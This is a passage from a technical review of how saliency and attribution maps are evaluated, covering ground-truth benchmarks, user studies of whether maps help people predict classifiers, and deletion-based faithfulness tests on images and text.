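Counting colours is also a much simpler task than recognising a cow. Each pixel contributes separately and equally to the count, so the correct map is obvious. In a trained network, a patch of fur may matter only if there is a head next to it. Such a case can have more than one correct map, as the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness shows.

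*FunnyBirds* (2023) comes closer to ordinary photographs. It uses computer-generated birds built from separate parts, converts each saliency map into a list of the parts it marks, and compares this list with the smallest set of parts that is important by design. In one of its examples, Grad-CAM marked fewer parts than it should have. Comparing parts makes more sense than comparing pixels when a classifier recognises shapes. But when a network has learned its own weights, an answer key based on the design of the images is reliable only if the network uses what the designers intended.

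Tomsett and colleagues had also first tried testing against known answers, using rules to generate images like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They could obtain correct maps only for very simple models, and the results did not predict what they later found with more complex models and datasets. They gave up this approach and measured reliability instead.

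## Whether the automatic scores predict what helps people

Researchers usually present attribution methods as a way for people to understand a model, but people may learn nothing about a classifier from a saliency map that does well on every automatic test. If the methods with the best scores were also the most useful to people, a developer could choose one by its score and skip the user study. *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 experiments with people, 14 of which compared the participants' performance with automatic scores. Three experiments show how much such a comparison can establish.

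### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues reason that someone who has understood a classifier's rules can apply them to new images. They therefore measured usefulness by how well people predicted a classifier's decisions:

1. A participant studied five images, each with the classifier's decision and a saliency map.
2. The participant saw seven new images without maps and predicted the classifier's decision on each. The five examples remained available, so nobody had to memorise them.
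3. The participant repeated both steps twice with other images, making 21 predictions in all.

A second group did the same without ever seeing a map. After K examples, the usefulness of an attribution method is

usefulness(K) = accuracy of people trained with maps / accuracy of people trained without maps.

The final score summarises this ratio over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference, and a score of 1.2 means people with maps were right 20% more often.

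Colin and colleagues hid the maps while people predicted the classifier's decisions, because a map can reveal the decision. If a method drew a different symbol for each class, people would predict every decision correctly without understanding how the classifier made it.

A third group, the control, studied maps of whatever stands out visually in the image, computed without the classifier. This checks whether people do better merely because a coloured overlay makes them look more carefully.

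The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice task in reading saliency maps, a quiz on the instructions or one of three repeated images. They collected data from 1,150 people and analysed 723. The results therefore describe attentive people who can read saliency maps, and other users may benefit less.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The experiment had three tasks. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet separated kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the decisions shown were wrong, so a participant who named the animal correctly every time would predict the classifier's answer half the time.

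The table gives the usefulness scores. An asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no maps.

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradients times pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

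Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies. After 15 examples, people who had studied its maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. All methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13 on the leaves, and none scored above 1.00 on the foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on two tasks.

The husky result is much better than Kim and colleagues' result with pictures and captions, although both experiments asked people to work out which of two parts of an image mattered. Kim and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, whose broad patches may be easier to read when the answer is "the background". They also asked for ratings of importance, whereas Colin and colleagues trained people with several rounds of examples.

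Colin and colleagues conclude from the control condition that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group did worse than the group without maps on two of the three tasks but slightly better on the leaves task, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups on any task.

The control maps mark what stands out, which will often be the animal, the wrong answer in the husky task. A method that always marked the background, whatever the classifier did, would probably have been as useful as Grad-CAM, and the control does not rule this out. A high score therefore shows that people learned something true about this classifier, but not that the method would have found a different rule in a different classifier.

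### People without opinions

When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE, they argued that leaving people out frees an evaluation from human bias. The husky task shows that researchers can also limit bias in a study with human participants. Participants' predictions counted as correct if they matched the classifier's decision, even when the classifier was wrong about the animal. Nobody asked them whether they liked a map or found it convincing.

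The classifier that recognises cows by grass will miss a cow on a beach. People who have studied faithful maps, which highlight the grass, will expect this, but people who have studied plausible maps, which highlight the cow, will expect the classifier to recognise it. The plausible maps would be rated higher in a rating study, even though they lead people to the wrong prediction here.

People's expectations can still affect the result. Someone who is sure that classifiers recognise animals by their bodies may dismiss highlighted grass as noise and give a faithful map too low a score. But this bias does little to make a false map look useful.

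### Six methods on a graph

Colin and colleagues then plotted usefulness against the deletion score for the six attribution methods on each task. They found no pattern that explained why maps failed on the foxes. On the other two tasks, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. They call the relation weak and possibly negative, and warn that too much attention to faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with the insertion score and with μFidelity, which measures the correlation between a map's values for random groups of pixels and the drop in class score when those groups are replaced. Neither predicted usefulness better than the deletion score did.

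The warning is much stronger than the evidence. The paper graphs the relation but reports no correlation coefficients, and coefficients based on only six methods could establish only a limited amount. A correlation across six methods must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between deletion scores and usefulness were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six.

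Pooling the three tasks doesn't solve the problem, because each used a different classifier, and deletion areas are unreliable for comparing maps across classifiers. Two of the tasks also left little to predict. No method was useful on the foxes, and the scores on the leaves were so close that their order may be due to chance. The methods differed clearly only on the husky task.

The value used to replace deleted pixels may also have influenced the graph. Colin and colleagues' version of integrated gradients started from an image of zeros, and gradients times pixel values gives no importance to a pixel whose value is zero. If the deletion test also used zeros, it may have favored both methods. Gradients times pixel values ranked last or joint last in usefulness on the first two tasks, so an undeservedly good deletion score for this method alone could produce much of an apparent negative relation.

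The experiment is evidence that a deletion score doesn't closely predict usefulness, because a nearly perfect relation would have been visible even with six methods. It can't distinguish a moderate relation from none, and it gives no good reason to think that making maps more faithful makes them less useful.

### Maps that are too hard to read

Colin and colleagues explain the tension between the two properties as a trade-off between completeness and understandability. A list of all the classifier's weights would be entirely faithful but unusable, while a very simple explanation is easy to grasp but may mislead people about the classifier. Colin and colleagues expect the most useful explanations to lie somewhere in between.

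To test whether complicated maps were the problem, they measured each map's complexity by its file size as a compressed image, much as Samek and colleagues had done. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky task, but the leaf task gave no clear result. Complexity also didn't explain the failure in the fox task, where the maps were no more complex than in the other tasks.

Gradients and SmoothGrad illustrate how readability matters. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient maps break up a large important area into scattered specks, so that people don't recognise it as the background. SmoothGrad averages out much of this noise and scored 1.20 on the huskies, compared with 1.06 for plain gradients. On the leaves, where the classifier seems to use fine features such as veins and edges, both scored 1.13. The coarse patches of Grad-CAM and occlusion worked best on the background but didn't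 help significantly with the leaves.

The best level of detail therefore depends on what the classifier uses, which makes the trade-off between faithfulness and readability less general than it sounds. A complete description of a network is harder to read than a map, but the more faithful of two maps isn't necessarily harder to read. SmoothGrad made the maps in the husky task easier to use, and the experiment doesn't show that it made them less faithful.

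A direct test would have to vary the faithfulness of the maps while keeping them equally readable. For example, some participants could see maps of the classifier they are predicting, while others see maps that the same method produced for a similar classifier that relies on different features. The two sets would look alike, but only the first would be faithful to the classifier in the task. Colin and colleagues compared different methods instead, so readability and faithfulness changed together.

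### The place without the reason

The fox task suggests a different obstacle, which is that a saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matter. Suppose the classifier distinguishes the two foxes by their ears, and a map correctly marks the ears. A participant still doesn't know whether the ears' size, colour or outline matters. In the husky task, knowing that the background mattered was enough, because snow and grass look very different.

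Colin and colleagues measured how similar the regions a method marked in the images of each class looked, using a measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The values ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across the six methods, the correlation between similarity and usefulness, calculated from their published figures, is −0.97 on the huskies and −0.62 on the leaves, so methods that marked more distinctive regions tended to be more useful.

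They suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain similarity, however faithful they are. But integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.41 on the leaves, as high as any method on the foxes, and still helped significantly, which doesn't fit a fixed limit. The general explanation remains plausible, but it is also based on six methods per task.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Participants who saw LRP maps learned about some image features a network was sensitive to, but the maps helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

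These cases weaken the common criticism that an automatic test is flawed if its scores don't predict what helps people. A perfectly faithful map of the fox classifier might mark the ears and still not help people. It should score well on deletion, because the score is meant to measure faithfulness. If people can't use the map, the cause is its format and the task, not an error in the test.

It is safer to infer that a map is accurate from how much it helps people than to infer that it will help them from its deletion score. People can hardly learn to predict a classifier from maps that misrepresent it, so a map that helps a great deal in this task probably contains some truth. If deletion ranked such a map near the bottom, we would have reason to doubt the deletion score. The critics are right that a better deletion score doesn't show that a method will help its users more.

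### Naming the emotion on a masked face

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, gave people and a classifier the same incomplete pictures. They used gradients, LRP or guided backpropagation to rank the pixels in photographs of angry and happy faces. They then showed only the highest-ranked pixels, increasing the visible share of the face from 5% to 60% in ten steps. At each step, 62 online workers named the emotion or chose "I don't know". For the classifier, the procedure was similar to an insertion test.

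People clearly did best with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then gradients. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Above 45%, everyone recognised the emotion with any method. The classifier's results gave no stable order, and gradients sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people are unstable and don't represent what is useful to people.

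The classifier was a poor choice for this comparison. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), a longer account of the experiment, reports that it was right on about 59% of 114 complete photographs. Always answering "happy" would have been right on 61%, since 69 of the photographs showed happy faces. The automatic score depended on whether the classifier recognised the correct emotion in a masked face, but it could barely do so in a complete one. The comparison with people also appears to rest on only ten photographs. Even a good test would probably produce an unstable ranking in these conditions.

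The human score has a different weakness. Participants named the emotion on the face, not the classifier's decision, so they did well when the visible pixels formed a recognisable face, whether or not the classifier had used those pixels. An edge detector's sketch of the eyes and mouth might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test one. Guided backpropagation is good at drawing recognisable objects, but when Hooker and colleagues retrained classifiers, it was mostly worse than a random ranking at finding pixels that a classifier can't replace.

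The 2019 account also warns about the most helpful maps. When the classifier was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods, which the researchers interpret as a harmful bias towards the algorithm. But when 6% to 15% of the pixels were visible, people were almost twice as likely to give any answer with guided backpropagation as with gradients. More answers also mean more wrong answers, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for this.

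The study therefore shows that people and a weak classifier respond differently to the same masked faces, but not whether an automatic test can predict how well people will understand a classifier.

### Deciding whether the classifier is right

Many users already have a classifier's decision and need to know whether to accept it, rather than to predict what the classifier will decide. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this task with 320 lay users and 11 experts. Each participant saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct.

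Most groups saw something else as well. Two groups had saliency maps, from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small area that gives the highest class score. A third had maps from a program that finds the most prominent object and knows nothing of the classifier. A fourth saw the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the photograph. The lay users' average accuracy was:

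| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the similar images helped users significantly more than Grad-CAM and the object maps did, but not significantly more than extremal perturbation. On the dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar images were both significantly worse than showing nothing else. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a map often marks a large part of the dog's body without identifying a feature that distinguishes the breed. The similar images often show a breed almost identical to the right one, and lay users can't tell the two apart, as with the kit foxes and red foxes.

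The results depend heavily on the mix of photographs. Only a third of the images in the table had correct labels. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the researchers had slightly altered the last third to mislead the classifier. When they left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, maps looked better on ImageNet. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time, and people with only the label and the confidence were right 84.79% of the time. With maps, people were right up to 88.77% of the time.

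However, users of all three kinds of map, including the maps of the most prominent object, outscored the program by about six to eight percentage points. The object maps contain no information about the classifier, so much of the benefit must come from something else. They may have drawn attention to the object. Nguyen and colleagues also report that users of the object maps rejected labels more often than other users did, which helps whenever the classifier is wrong.

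The experts, who were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, averaged 68.00% with Grad-CAM and 76.67% with similar images. Only five experts used Grad-CAM and six used similar images, so the size of this difference is very uncertain, but there is no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes its maps more useful for this task.

### The scores that Nguyen and colleagues compared

Nguyen and colleagues also report that three automatic scores correlate poorly with people's accuracy. The scores were the pointing game and two measures of how well a map overlaps with a box that a person had drawn around the object. All three depend on human annotation and none runs the classifier on an altered image, so the result is not direct evidence against perturbation tests, although the paper's introduction mentions deletion among the unproven measures.

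They calculated the correlations image by image for Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation. Grad-CAM's correlations on ImageNet were between 0.15 and 0.22, and all the others were between −0.12 and 0.07. Maps that marked the object more accurately were therefore hardly more useful, which is a good reason not to choose an attribution method by its pointing game score.

Even this conclusion is based only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The researchers used only these because the boxes belong to the correct class, so the right answer was always to accept the label. The correlations therefore show whether well-placed maps make people more willing to accept correct labels, but not whether such maps help people notice mistakes, which is often why people consult them.

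Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that are most sufficient for the class, which is close to what insertion measures. Its maps were the only ones that made people worse at judging dog breeds, so they would have been an interesting test case for the perturbation scores. But without insertion scores for these maps, and with only two attribution methods, we can't draw conclusions about insertion in general.

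### How much the choice of method matters

Of the 68 experiments in the review, 47 compared people who had saliency maps with people who had no explanation. The maps improved performance in 55% of these experiments, worsened it in 30% and made no difference in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because an experiment can have different outcomes under different conditions.

Saliency maps helped more often when people had to work out what the classifier was doing than when they had to judge the image itself. In the first kind of task, they usually helped only when the classifier was wrong, and in the second, only when it was right. The attribution method had surprisingly little effect.

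Automatic scores such as deletion rank saliency methods. If people do about equally well with all of the methods, even a perfect measure of faithfulness can't predict the small differences that remain. A developer who wants to know whether saliency maps will help would then do better to consider the task before comparing the methods' scores.

The review goes further, arguing that nobody can infer usefulness from automatic scores because the two usually diverge. For faithfulness scores, it cites four studies, including those by Colin and colleagues and by Biessmann and Refiano. Colin and colleagues tested few methods, and Biessmann and Refiano used a weak classifier, so their studies support a more modest conclusion, that nobody has yet shown such an inference to be safe.

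### User studies since 2025

Settling the question would take an experiment that measures opinions, performance and automatic scores for the same maps. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 166 participants. It compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, showing each participant only one kind of map. The design measures satisfaction and performance separately, whereas many studies mix them up. But two rankings of three methods can't establish much, whether they agree or not, because there are only six possible orders. An automatic score unrelated to usefulness would still match the order of the participants' results one time in six.

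In other recent studies, participants gave judgements instead of performing a task. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of seven artworks they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary", then ranked maps from seven attribution methods. The study was designed to test how well the maps match human perception, so it measures plausibility.

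*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports both human ratings and ROAD scores for three versions of a classifier. The 65 participants rated how sufficient the maps were for understanding a decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for training on misleading images and 3.33 for the version with added smoothing. The corresponding ROAD scores were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10, and 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on a collection of clothing images. The ratings improved a lot, while the ROAD scores improved slightly or not at all. However, the study didn't ask participants to predict the classifier's next decision, so the ratings don't show whether the maps would help people do that.

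The same limitation applies to *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026). Counterfactual explanations state what would have to change in a case for the model to decide differently, for example that a mushroom would be classified as edible if it had a different odour. In the study, 167 people rated 85 of these explanations, which were also scored on seven automatic measures, such as how many features the explanation changes. The measures generally correlated weakly with the ratings, the correlations varied between datasets, and combining several measures did not reliably improve the predictions. The gap between automatic measures and people's ratings therefore isn't peculiar to saliency maps. But none of the seven measures is a perturbation test of a saliency map, so the result is not direct evidence of whether deletion or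 insertion predicts usefulness.

### Matching the test to the question

A map can also fail to help because it shows something other than what the user wants to know. Someone who wonders why a classifier chose "kit fox" over "red fox" learns little from a map of everything that supports "kit fox", since most of it would support "red fox" too. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose sorting explanations by whether the user's question is about a single class or a contrast between two, and by whether it concerns a narrow class such as "husky" or a whole group such as "dog".

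They offer four perturbation tests for questions that deletion doesn't cover. The test for a contrast between two classes, A and B, uses a map of the evidence for B over A. A program blackens the top-ranked pixels in steps from 10% to 90% of the image and averages A's lead over B:

contrast score = average of [f_A(x′) − f_B(x′)],

where f_A and f_B are the two class scores and x′ is the altered image. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.5 for "kit fox" and 0.4 for "red fox". If removing the evidence for "red fox" changes these to 0.6 and 0.2, the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.4. A high score is good. The formula doesn't subtract the original lead, so a very confident classifier gets high scores with almost any map, and only maps of the same classifier are comparable.

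The test for a whole group averages the drop in class score over all its members. For example, in a group of two breeds, husky and malamute, a map might mark the fur pattern that separates them. Removing those pixels might lower the husky score from 0.8 to 0.3 and raise the malamute score from 0.1 to 0.6. The average drop is zero, so the map fails the group test. Deletion uses only the husky score, so it would rate the same map highly. Both results are right, because the map is a good answer to "Why a husky?" but not to "Why a dog?".

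The other two tests cover the contrasts between a class and the rest of its group and between two groups. Elisha and colleagues applied all four to several attribution methods, which they adapted where necessary to produce maps for each question. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the results included:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Contrast of two classes (higher is better) | Whole group (higher is better) |
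|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 25.07 | 46.17 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 22.10 | 41.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 22.64 | 42.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.45 | 13.48 | 27.64 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 15.91 | 33.16 |

IIA, which combines gradients from several layers of the network, had the best score in every column. Three of the proposal's authors had also helped to develop IIA, which raises the same suspicion that Samek and colleagues faced over LRP. The new tests ranked the methods in nearly the same order as deletion did, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Choosing a method by deletion would also have selected IIA, whatever the user's question. The proposal matters more for deciding which map to produce than which method to use.

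Elisha and colleagues describe their tests as aligned with users, but no users took part in these experiments, so it remains an assumption that people would learn more from a map that fits their question. The fox task would be a hard test of that assumption. A contrastive map could leave out the features that both species share, which would remove one source of confusion, but it would still mark the ears without showing what about them matters. Repeating the task with contrastive maps would show whether a better match to the user's question is enough to raise usefulness above 1.

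## Deleting words from text and comparing the result with readers' judgements

In the fox task, a map could mark the ears without showing what about them mattered. This is less of a problem with text, because someone who sees "terrible" highlighted in a film review can usually guess which way the word pushed the classifier. Automatic scores and people's judgements should therefore be most likely to agree on text.

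### Removing words until the decision changes

The deletion test needs little adaptation for text. A program removes words in the order the map ranks them and runs the classifier after each removal. AOPC is calculated as it is for images. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018), Dong Nguyen also measured the switching point, the share of words a program has to delete before the classifier changes its decision. If a review has 200 words and the decision changes after 12 deletions, the switching point is 6%. A lower switching point is better. It can be measured even if a classifier returns only a label, but it doesn't measure how far the class score moves before the decision changes.

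Researchers still have to choose what, if anything, replaces a deleted word. Zhou and Shah delete the word and close the gap. *Normalized AOPC* replaces it with a placeholder that models such as BERT saw during their general training, or with an end-of-text marker for GPT-2, which has no such placeholder. Either way, the result may read as nonsense. The paper argues that this should not matter for faithfulness. It is a more serious problem if the text is unfamiliar to the classifier.

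Nguyen used film reviews, classified as positive or negative, and newsgroup messages about Christianity or atheism. The classifiers were logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and a small neural network that got 83.2% of the reviews and 93.9% of the messages right. Nguyen made the saliency maps using gradients, LIME with 500 to 5,000 altered copies of each text, and omission, the text version of occlusion.

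For logistic regression, the correct ranking of words is known because each word's contribution follows from its weight. Deleting words in that order changed the decision after an average of 4.5% of a review's words. The average was 4.7% for LIME with 5,000 copies, 17.5% for LIME with 500 copies and 65.9% for a random ranking. The switching point therefore distinguished better maps from worse ones, though a model that only adds up weights is an easy case.

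### Guessing the network's decision

Nguyen then showed online workers texts with the ten or twenty highest-ranked words highlighted and asked them to guess the network's decision, whether or not that decision was correct. The network had misclassified 62 of the 162 reviews in this experiment. Five workers judged each version of a text, which gave 8,100 judgements on reviews and 7,200 on messages. The table shows their guesses alongside the switching points, which are averages over all test texts.

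| Maps | Reviews: switching point | Reviews: correct guesses | Messages: switching point | Messages: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 52.2% | 88.8% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 19.7% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 6.6% | 85.1% | 25.9% | 76.1% |
| Omission | 6.4% | 86.8% | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| Gradients | 6.4% | 85.1% | 22.3% | 79.0% |

The two measures rank the five kinds of map identically on the messages. On the reviews, they differ only in the order of the best three, which are practically equal.

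For single texts, the agreement was much weaker. Nguyen correlated the share of workers who guessed correctly with each map's automatic scores. On the reviews, the correlations with AOPC ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the class and on whether the network was right. Those with the switching point ranged from −0.08 to −0.28, where a negative value means agreement. Nguyen calls this agreement moderate, which overstates it, especially since some of it must come from the random maps that were included. However, five workers give only a rough estimate of how helpful a map is, which lowers the correlations.

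The classifier's confidence also confounds the comparison. On the reviews, its correlation with the switching point was between 0.81 and 0.93 for all the real methods, because a confident decision takes more deletions to overturn even with a perfect map. Workers also guessed confident decisions more easily. When Nguyen allowed for confidence and for whether the decision was right, both automatic measures still predicted the workers' success on the reviews. But confidence, correctness and the automatic measure together explained only 18% of the variation in that success when the measure was the switching point, and 13% when it was AOPC.

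For one group of correctly classified messages, the correlations even had the wrong sign. Nguyen suspects that the network's odd word associations confused the workers. In one email from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "thank", "seminary" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. The network classified the email as Christianity with high confidence, and deleting a few words changed the classification. The map was apparently faithful, but the workers guessed atheism because they couldn't have known that "thank" was more common in the Christianity newsgroup.

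A last experiment comes close to the direct test that was missing for images, in which maps differ in faithfulness but are equally easy to read. Nguyen took the ten words that the gradient maps highlighted in each review and replaced some of them with random words from the same review. The overall shares of correct guesses are calculated from the published results:

| Random words among the ten | AOPC | Correct guesses |
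|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 65% |

Here, people's success fell steadily with the deletion score. But the maps also became less plausible, because a random word rarely expresses an opinion of a film.

### Why the result differs from the image experiments

Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the predictions so that the maps could not reveal the decision. Nguyen's workers saw the highlights on the text they were judging, so if most of the highlighted words praised the film, a worker could infer that the network had chosen "positive".

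This could make a map look useful even if the network had relied on other words. Unlike the guessing task, a deletion test could detect such a map.

But the highlights added to what the text already suggested. When the network had mistaken a positive review for a negative one, workers who saw ten random words highlighted guessed its output correctly only 35.5% of the time, because they went by the review itself. With ten words from the gradient maps highlighted, 72.9% of guesses were correct. Nguyen also points out that a single word is often enough to decide the answer in both tasks, and doubts that the same methods and tests would be adequate for tasks where it isn't.

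### Marked passages beside deletion scores

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared maps with passages that readers had marked beforehand, instead of asking readers to guess. ERASER is a benchmark of seven annotated text collections, including film reviews, reports of clinical trials and claims to be checked against sources. Average text length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words) across the collections. Annotators agreed well in the six collections where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, with a Cohen's κ of 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

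Annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify an answer. A saliency map that highlights other valid evidence would then lose points unfairly. To avoid this, DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in parts of some datasets.

The benchmark reports plausibility and faithfulness separately. Its plausibility score is 1 if a map ranks every marked word above every unmarked one. It measures faithfulness by comprehensiveness (removing the top-ranked tokens) and sufficiency (keeping only those tokens), each averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The table gives the plausibility score ("match") and comprehensiveness ("drop") for three collections. Higher is better for both.

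| Ranking | Film reviews: match | Film reviews: drop | Reading questions: match | Reading questions: drop | Sentence pairs: match | Sentence pairs: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

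The two scores ranked the three methods in opposite orders on the film reviews and the reading questions. Attention matched the human annotations best on both, but on the reading questions, deleting the words it ranked highest barely changed the classifier's output. On the sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, LIME did best on both scores.

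DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention agrees better with people's judgements but is less faithful. The evidence for better agreement is weaker than it looks. On a collection of common-sense questions, attention matched people's judgements best, with a score of 0.606, but the random ranking scored 0.594. On the two collections with the longest texts, attention scored just over 0.5 and everything else scored below 0.08. Attention's score there may be an artefact, because a map that gives every word the same value can also score about 0.5 if the program joins the two ends of the underlying curve with a straight line. LIME's large drops should also be read with some caution, because LIME makes its maps by removing words, much as the test does.

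The drops are not comparable across collections, because each collection has its own classifier. *Normalized AOPC* tried every order of deleting words from short reviews and found that the best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first classifier and poor for the second. Rescaling the scores to these limits often changed the ranking of the classifiers, but it hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods on any one classifier.

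ERASER also includes classifiers that first select a passage and then classify the text using only that passage. DeYoung and colleagues treat these passages as faithful by construction and score only how well they match human annotation. However, the component that selects the passage may already have determined the answer and selected text that leads to it. Hase and colleagues use such a case as an example of an explanation that does not give people the information they expect from it.

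### Readers' marks are not the truth about a model

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that it is a mistake to treat human-marked words as the correct saliency map. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a collection of multiple-choice reading exams, and it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. Then they deleted the questions, leaving only the passage and the answer options. The model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence.

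A person needs the question, so a faithful map of this model might match human annotation badly, like the map that marks the grass behind a cow. Ju and colleagues don't dismiss such comparisons entirely. Attribution methods usually have no access to the annotations, so a close match may reflect something in the model, but a mismatch is no evidence that a map is unfaithful.

They see a similar error in consistency tests, where an attribution method scores worse if a slight rewording changes the map but not the decision. The model may have based the same decision on different words. To show this, they trained a classifier that selects about a fifth of the words in a sentence and decides from those alone. They then searched for rewordings that left the decision unchanged but altered the selection as much as possible. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version with about 10% of the words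 changed in which the classifier selected none of the words it had selected before, or their synonyms. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect.

### Whether deletion is just another attribution method

Ju and colleagues also reject deletion tests. When a test deletes a single word, it is the same calculation as omission, an attribution method they call leave-one-out. They therefore conclude that a deletion test measures how closely two attribution methods agree, not whether either is faithful.

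They compared three methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Besides leave-one-out, these were Marg and HEDGE. Marg replaces each word with likely alternatives that a language model proposes. HEDGE divides a sentence into phrases and scores each phrase by blanking out the rest. Higher values are better in all three tests:

| Method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced with likely ones | Unimportant words blanked |
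|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.984 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. This is a problem for leave-one-out and Marg, because which one scores higher depends only on what replaces the deleted words. HEDGE, by contrast, came last in every test that removed important words and first only when the researchers removed unimportant ones, which tests sufficiency.

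The general objection goes too far, because a fall in the class score is a fact about the classifier even if some attribution method uses the same fact to make its maps. Ju and colleagues rely on such a fact themselves when they delete the exam questions to find out whether the model needs them. The real difficulty is that deletion shows only how the classifier responds to one change, and it can respond differently to others.

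Zhou and Shah's experiments with planted words help show how much deletion scores can reveal. They gave film reviews random labels and added words that indicated the label, so a classifier could learn only from those words. They then tested the word rankings that their search found by maximising the combined deletion and insertion score. If that score measured only similarity to an arbitrary method, these rankings would have no reason to place the planted words near the top.

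When the planted evidence was a single word, such as "awful" or "excellent", the search always ranked it first. When a whole sentence marked one of the two labels, the search ranked 92% of its words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME and 24% for a random ranking. When both labels had a planted sentence, the search found 67%, slightly less than LIME (72%) and plain gradients (70%). Zhou and Shah explain that deleting such a sentence doesn't create evidence for the other label.

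Plain gradients did far worse than the search on the combined score (0.218 against 0.720) but found the planted sentences about as well. A good deletion score is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but even a much better score does not necessarily mean a more accurate map. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which also planted words that give away the label, similarly found that some versions of previously dismissed attribution methods exposed those words better than supposedly superior methods did.

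### What replaces the class score in generated text

A language model that generates text writes its response one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. It has no fixed list of classes. If it answers with a single word such as "positive", that word's probability can serve as the class score, but a longer response needs another measure.

The usual solution is to keep the original response fixed and calculate how probable it would be after a change to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes the sentences of a prompt in ranked order and tracks this probability, while *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same test with its logarithm. Because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every additional token, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses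 an average per token:

score = exp[ (1/n) · Σ log p(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ], summed over t = 1, …, n,

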